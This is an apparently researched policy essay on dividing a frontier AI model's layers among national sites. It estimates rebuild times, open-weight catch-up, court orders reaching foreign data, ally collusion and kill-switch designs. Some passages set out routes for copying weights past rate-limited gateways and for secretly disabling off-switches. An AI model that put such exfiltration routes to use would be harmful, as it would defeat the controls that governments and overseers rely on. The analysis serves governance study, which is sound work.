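| Chips the state can use | Hardness 40% | Hardness 10% | Hardness 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 58 days | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| The US half, 50,000 | 116 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| One other founder's share, 6,250 | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 23 days |
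| The same share, plus 27,500 Rubin GPUs | 50 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |

The last row is based on a real project. NVIDIA is working with a company called Noetra on a national AI data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs in Japan, one of Forethought's founders. Each GPU does 4×10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, four times as many as a chip in the example. This data centre alone would cut Japan's rebuilding time at 40% hardness from two and a half years to seven weeks. The GPUs are more than four times as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, though training at lower precision is harder to get right.

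The shortest times in the table are too optimistic because engineers would first have to connect the chips, prepare the data and find a retraining method that works. This could take weeks and use a lot of compute in failed attempts. But they could do much of this work before the seizure. A government already hosts its own stage, so it could secretly copy those layers and start training replacements for the others at another site while still taking part in the project.

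Forethought's draft treaty wouldn't necessarily cover this. It requires members to get approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, twice what it took to train the example's model. Rebuilding that model would stay below the threshold even at a hardness of 100%. Rebuilding a model trained with 5×10²⁷ operations would stay below it at any hardness under 20%. The project could lower the threshold, as the draft allows, and it would probably also need a separate rule against training on any part of the shared model.

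The problem is worse for models that took less compute to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each. Rebuilding a model that took 10²⁶ operations, at 40% hardness, would take the example's 100,000 chips less than 12 days. But Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of the statement on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3×10²⁶ operations.

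A state can also wait for more chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one data centre could already complete more than 20 such runs each month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, a common estimate, the 40% rebuild would have taken about 15 days at the first data centre and would take less than a day and a half at the Wisconsin site. Most countries have nothing similar. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. A job that takes ten days at Colossus 2 would therefore take nearly five months at the Huawei site.

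### How much the siting rule delays the US

Among the founders, the US has by far the most chips outside the project. 新智元 cites a SpaceX filing describing an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power from Colossus 2, involving about 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The next table adds these GPUs to the project's chips, counting each as only 10¹⁵ operations per second. It compares the project in the example with one ten times as large, because MacAskill suggests funding training runs 3 or 10 times as large as would otherwise happen. Hardness is 40% throughout.

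| Chips the US can use | Project with 100,000 chips, model trained with 5×10²⁶ operations | Project with 1,000,000 chips, model trained with 5×10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's, plus 325,000 others | 14 days | 44 days |
| Half of the project's, plus 325,000 others | 15 days | 70 days |
| Only the 325,000 others | 18 days | 178 days |

Placing half of the chips abroad delays the US by about two days for the smaller project and nearly four weeks for the larger one, because the larger project's own chips are a much bigger part of what the US could use. The last row assumes that the founders' kill switches work and leave the American half useless. In the larger project, the switches add more than three months, far more than the siting rule does. The US could still reduce all of these times by taking more chips from other companies.

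### When a downloadable model is good enough

A state might not bother to rebuild anything if it could get a similar model for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best ones that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of AI progress. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 led with 368. Several earlier downloadable models were two to six months behind when they came out.

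These models are already useful to a hostile government. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. A state that seized a site could run such a model the same day.

If the shared model is about as good as the best public one, splitting it can therefore only protect a lead of about three months. After that, somebody will probably have published weights of similar quality. The delay that splitting causes is at most:

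delay = min(T, G − A)

T is the time to rebuild, G is the time downloadable models take to catch up, and A is the age of the shared model when the state seizes the site. A model seized two months after completion has only about one month of lead left to protect.

This also limits how useful completion hardness is. With a gap of 93 days and a brand-new model, rebuilding on all 100,000 chips in the first example takes longer than waiting once the hardness exceeds 64%. The threshold is 32% for the US half alone and 4% for a founder with 6,250 chips. Hardness above the threshold gains the partners nothing, because the state would do better to wait and download.

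The gap may be larger than Raschka's figure suggests. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how useful a model is on new work. If the gap is nine months, then at any hardness up to about 95% the US half could rebuild the model before an equally capable one appeared online.

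A state with many chips could also train its own model. Rebuilding the model in the example at 40% hardness takes 2×10²⁶ operations, more than twice the number used for the entire training of most of the Claude models released in 2026. Such a state might, however, lack Anthropic's data and methods. The seized layers are therefore most valuable to a government that has the chips but not the expertise, and less valuable to one whose companies build models of the same quality.

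All of this changes if the shared model is far ahead of anything public. Raschka notes that companies may have used private models to reach the scores he compares at an earlier date, and there is some evidence of such a lead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), has charts that include three models the company had not released. According to 机器之心, the newest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2.

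An international project could open a wider gap. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold per year, so a run ten times as large as any other would be about 17 months ahead of the trend. If downloadable models still trailed other developers' best models by three months, a state might have to wait about 20 months for a downloadable model as good as the project's. Forethought's plan would also slow competitors, because members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere, and other countries would have to stop too to receive the plan's benefits.

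Over a period that long, rebuilding would be the faster route for any state with enough chips, and the partners would get the full benefit of a high completion hardness. For the larger project in the second table, that would delay the US by 70 days, or by 178 if the kill switches work. In Forethought's note, MacAskill writes that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself. By that standard, 178 days would be very valuable, but the state would also have a much stronger reason to seize the site.

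## Whether sites in different countries answer to different governments

All of these delays depend on each government being able to reach only the site on its own territory. But a government may have power over the company that runs a foreign site, or over engineers who can log in to it. Dividing control between governments therefore requires separate companies, staff, keys and legal duties as well as separate countries, and even then friendly governments may act together.

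### Reaching a site abroad

Police and soldiers can seize a building only if they can get to it, so a border is a strong barrier to physical seizure. It is a much weaker barrier to a legal order, because a court or ministry sends the order to a company, and the company usually obeys to avoid being fined, having its managers jailed or losing its business at home. A border also does little to stop remote access. Large operators manage data centres from offices in other countries, and an engineer with the right account can copy files from any of those data centres.

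If two countries each host half of a model the size of Kimi K3, the foreign half takes up 1.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 19 minutes. The other governments may not know that their layers have been copied remotely, whereas they would know about an open seizure and still have their own layers.

How easily a site can prevent someone from smuggling out its weights depends on its place in the pipeline. The last site sends out only the chosen tokens, less than a megabyte per second even for a busy service. If its operators installed a gateway that limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, copying out its half of the weights would take about 16 days. The first site has to send activations, which come to about a gigabyte per second at the earlier example's rate of 74,000 tokens per second. Someone who used 5% of that capacity to smuggle out weights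 would need only about seven hours.

### Court orders for data in several countries

American courts have ruled on data that a company stores in fragments around the world. In August 2016, a federal court in Pennsylvania issued two search warrants for Google accounts. Google handed over the data it could confirm was in the United States and refused to produce the rest. Magistrate Judge Rueter (2017) explained in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* that Google's network splits some files into parts, stores the parts in different countries and moves them automatically. Google said it couldn't always tell where a file was. But the employees it allowed to retrieve the contents for legal orders all worked in the United States, and Rueter ordered Google to comply.

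*Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (Schwartz, 2018) calls this kind of network a "data shard" cloud, where a shard is a fragment of a customer's file rather than a block of a model's layers. Rueter reasoned that the search would take place in Pennsylvania, where FBI agents would read the copies. Scattering the fragments made no difference because one team could reassemble them. A divided model would be just as exposed if one company's engineers could retrieve every stage.

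An appeals court had reached the opposite result in 2016, when it ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Dublin. One judge who disagreed with the ruling pointed out that Microsoft "need only touch some keys in Redmond, Washington" to retrieve them. Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Act's main provision, in the US Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers customer data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

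The CLOUD Act probably doesn't reach an AI company's own weights, because it covers communications and records that concern a provider's customers. It might reach the weights if an international project rented space from an American cloud company, since the project would then be a customer. Warrants under the Act are also for criminal investigations, so a government that wanted a model for its armed forces would need to use another law or pass a new one.

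The principle behind the act predates it. In the 1980s, prosecutors investigating drug trafficking served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank argued that foreign law forbade it to hand them over, but the court held it in contempt, and an appeals court agreed that the US could demand the records. Having a branch in Miami was enough to give an American court power over the bank's records in the Caribbean. Other countries claim similar powers. *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) describes Belgian cases in which courts ordered Yahoo and Skype to produce evidence from outside Belgium.

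To predict whether a US court will order a company to disclose data, Hemmings and colleagues ask how much legal control and how much day-to-day control the company has over it. Full control of either kind is probably enough. A parent company might have a legal right to its foreign subsidiary's weights even if its own engineers never touch them, and a maintenance contractor might be able to copy weights it doesn't own. The partners would have to rule out both kinds of control.

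Foreign law can give a company grounds to refuse. US courts may weigh the other country's interests, and a company has a better case if it acted in good faith and would face severe penalties abroad. Each partner could therefore make it a serious crime to send its stage out of the country. But Schwartz expects that even then, courts may order compliance when quick access to the data matters a great deal, and a government would certainly argue that this is true of an advanced AI model.

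Blocking legal orders could also make physical seizure more likely. Woods warns in *Litigating Data Sovereignty* that if states' legitimate claims over cloud data go unmet, they will assert them by force, typically by taking control of network equipment on their own soil. For a properly divided model, seizure would be a better outcome than a successful legal order, since the state would get only the stage within its territory.

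### Separating the operators

Companies have tried to keep data out of reach of their own governments. Microsoft once offered a cloud service in Germany that stored customers' data only in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. An independent German company, T-Systems, held the encryption keys and controlled access to the buildings. Microsoft supplied the software, but its staff could see customer data only for specific tasks such as maintenance, with T-Systems' permission and supervision. Schwartz calls this a "data trust" and thinks Microsoft could have told an American court that it controlled only unreadable ones and zeros.

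Microsoft closed the service in 2021, after opening ordinary data centres in Germany. The arrangement suits stored files better than a running model, whose weights have to be readable in the chips' memory. Whoever writes the software for those chips could add an instruction to copy the weights out.

Under a 2017 treaty with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps backups of important state databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre there. The treaty gives this "data embassy" protection like that of an ordinary embassy, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's consent. If an invasion or cyberattack destroyed the servers in Estonia, the state could keep working from the backups.

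| Arrangement | Where the data is | Who can retrieve it | Government with the easiest legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's network in 2017 | Several countries, in fragments | Google staff in the US | United States |
| Microsoft's emails in the 2016 case | Ireland | Microsoft staff in Ireland and the US | United States, since the CLOUD Act |
| Microsoft's former German cloud | Germany | T-Systems | Germany |
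| Estonia's data embassy | Luxembourg | The Estonian state | Estonia |

A data embassy is a site that answers to a government other than that of the country it is in. Using such sites could defeat the purpose of a split. If the US had one stage at home and another in an embassy-style site in Japan, it would control both. If Germany had such a site in the US, it could legally keep American officials out but couldn't physically stop them. In 2024, Ecuador's police stormed Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president who had taken refuge there. A treaty gives the host more reason not to raid a site but doesn't make a raid any harder to carry out. It is safer for each government to have the site it controls on its own territory.

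Each stage also needs an operator that no other partner owns, and preferably one without much business in another partner's country. A Japanese cloud company that earned half its revenue in the US would struggle to refuse an American order. The people who can read the weights should live and work under the host country's law, and nobody abroad should have an account with the same access. The host government, rather than a shared administrator, should hold the keys to its stage.

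All the sites have to run compatible software, and it would be natural for one team to write it and send out updates. To keep that team from gaining access to every stage, each site would have to check the source code and build the programs itself. This would make repairs slower, and an urgent security fix might have to wait for several reviews.

Forethought's plan could easily fail these tests. It would contract out development to one or more companies, and its examples, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned. If the contractor's engineers could log in to the data centres abroad, the US government would have a legal route to every stage. To prevent this, the contractor could send its code and instructions to local operators, who would run them and return only approved results. That would be slow and irritating for researchers used to working directly on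 the machines, so the project would face constant pressure to make exceptions.

### The 1946 plan to spread atomic plants

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which advisers wrote for the US State Department in 1946, proposed a similar use of geography to control nuclear weapons. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that make material for atomic bombs, and it would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. A nation could still seize the plants and stockpiles on its territory, but this wouldn't make it dominant because other nations would have similar plants within their own borders.

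This is closer to dividing an AI project's chips than its weights. Each atomic plant would have worked alone, and a nation that seized one could have started making bomb material. The safeguard was that its rivals could do the same. If a state seized its share of a divided model, neither it nor its former partners would have a working system. If that state later rebuilt the model, the others would have to rebuild it too, or already have a good substitute, to keep up.

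The report's history also suggests that copies that exist before an agreement starts could be an obstacle to it. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the report's plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it, objecting in part that the US would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. Governments asked to accept one stage each would have the same complaint if the country that trained the model still had a complete copy. Serious officials found dispersal attractive, but nobody built the system that the report described, so it isn't evidence that dispersal works.

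### Nexperia's divided production

The dispute over Nexperia is a better test because the company actually split in two. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its factories in Germany and Britain put circuits onto silicon wafers, and about 70% of the chips that began in Europe then went to China, where workers cut them from the wafers and packaged them.

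On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared the loss of important technology and production in Europe. A Dutch court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive in early October. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and later that month the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the main packaging plant in Dongguan, citing unpaid bills.

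Neither half could keep up normal production alone. The European side could still make wafers, but its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines could package less than half of them. The Chinese side could package chips only until it used up its stock of wafers. Within weeks, Honda had to stop production at a car factory in Mexico for lack of parts.

Both sides then began to replace what they had lost. By the end of 2025, the Chinese unit was arranging to buy wafers from Chinese manufacturers, and the European side was planning more packaging in Southeast Asia. Neither had fully replaced its missing stage by then, because new factory lines take time to install and carmakers test parts from a new source before using them. The governments had already eased their restrictions in November, when China allowed exports for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order.

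The time it takes to replace Nexperia's chips is a poor guide to how long it would take to rebuild a model. Several other companies already make similar wafers or package similar chips, but nobody sells replacements for a model's missing layers. However, a state with enough AI chips might train new layers in weeks, faster than a manufacturer can install and test a production line.

The dispute is more informative about who controls a foreign site. Dutch authorities had legal power over the headquarters, but the Chinese unit told its employees that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the Chinese government supported it. A company's home government therefore can't always command a plant abroad when the host government is determined to resist. This is encouraging for a divided model, but weights, unlike the Dongguan factory, can be copied over the internet. A host government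 that wanted to protect a set of weights would have to cut off foreign administrators before they used their access, which may mean acting before there is any open dispute.

### Several governments with one will

A project can separate its operators perfectly and still fail if the governments behind them cooperate with the seizing state. They might do so willingly, because they face the same enemy, or under pressure. Suppose a state needs two foreign governments to hand over their stages, and each has a probability *p* of agreeing. The chance that both agree is:

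P = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 if they decide independently to 1 if they always decide alike. With *p* at 20%, the chance is 4% if the governments decide independently, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if they always decide alike, in which case the second foreign site adds no protection.

Nobody can measure these numbers in advance, but the correlation among close allies is probably high. The US has tens of thousands of troops in each of Germany, Japan and South Korea, and all three rely on its nuclear protection. A threat to withdraw that protection could sway all three at once. A war against a common enemy could also sway them together, without any threat, because the allies might want the model to run at full speed in one place.

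Other countries could also put pressure on the US. In Forethought's note, MacAskill says they could push it into a joint project by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, banning their citizens from working on American AI projects, or closing their markets to American AI products. The Netherlands has particular leverage because its company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. MacAskill also suggests that a small group of democracies should form a coalition before negotiating with the US, to gain bargaining power. The coalition would help its members refuse an American demand for their stages, and it would also make it easier for them to combine those stages without the US.

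Collusion would be much less likely if rivals held different stages of the model, because China would be very unlikely to hand its layers to the US, or the US to China. But each would have working layers to study, might be able to read some of the other's prompts, and could switch the model off, so neither would want to rely on it for defence. The model might still suit a narrow shared purpose, such as analysing evidence about whether both countries were keeping to an agreement. Neutral countries are less likely than allies to side with one power, but a small neutral country may find it hard to resist pressure from a large power.

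A site doesn't always answer to the government of the country it is in. *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for slowing down AI development, relies on this. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the US would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the US. If either power broke the agreement, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. The plan depends less on what Mongolia and Canada want than on which rival's missiles can reach the data centres.

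Adding a third power makes the plan less stable. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up, it would probably have some data centres within reach of the US and others within reach of China. The US alone could no longer destroy all of Europe's chips, and China and Europe might break the agreement together. With a two-of-three threshold, a divided model would have a similar problem, since any two governments could run it without the third.

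### Concentrating the chips instead

The multi-sovereign deterrence plan would concentrate chips instead of dispersing them. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips into a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing ones, where it would develop AI and monitor everything that went in or out. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the chips remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state could strike one with missiles as a last resort without killing many people.

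The main argument for concentrating chips in a few large sites is that these are easier to watch than many small ones. Inspectors can count the chips, check what they are doing and compare deliveries with factory records. There are also fewer places from which weights can leak. If one organisation has most of the chips, states have less reason to race one another, and the organisation can spend more time making its models safe. Training across many sites would work against all of this by making secret projects harder to find. The methods that let treaty partners train a model in pieces could also help others hide a training run, which is a serious drawback of developing them, even though researchers have already published many of them.

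Supporters of dispersal can reply that a concentrated site puts the whole model in one place. All 2.8 terabytes of weights for a model like Kimi K3 could leave over a 100-gigabit connection in under four minutes, and bombing the building afterwards wouldn't retrieve them. Forethought raises the same problem with Plan A. A state that broke the agreement might secretly disable the off-switches, copy out the weights and prepare to defend its data centres before anyone noticed. The other states would then have to choose between accepting the breach and starting a very destructive conflict, and hesitating for a few days could be too long.

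Stopping a divided model is a much easier decision than bombing a data centre, because the foreign governments only have to stop processing activations. Their threat to stop is therefore more believable, and carrying it out harms far fewer people. But the state keeps its working chips, which an off-switch could disable or a missile could destroy.

The partners could combine the two designs by using three or four large, remote sites, each under a different government and running one stage. Inspectors would have only a few buildings to watch, and none would contain the whole model. Users would have to accept the network delay, and the off-switches would have to work on the chips at every site.

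The combination would still depend on governments staying independent, though the off-switches could help if some didn't. If any 30% of members could turn off the chips, a group would need the loyalty of more than 70% to keep them running. Three governments that hosted all the stages could assemble the model on their own. The remaining members could still switch off the project's chips, but not a rack that one of the three had bought elsewhere.
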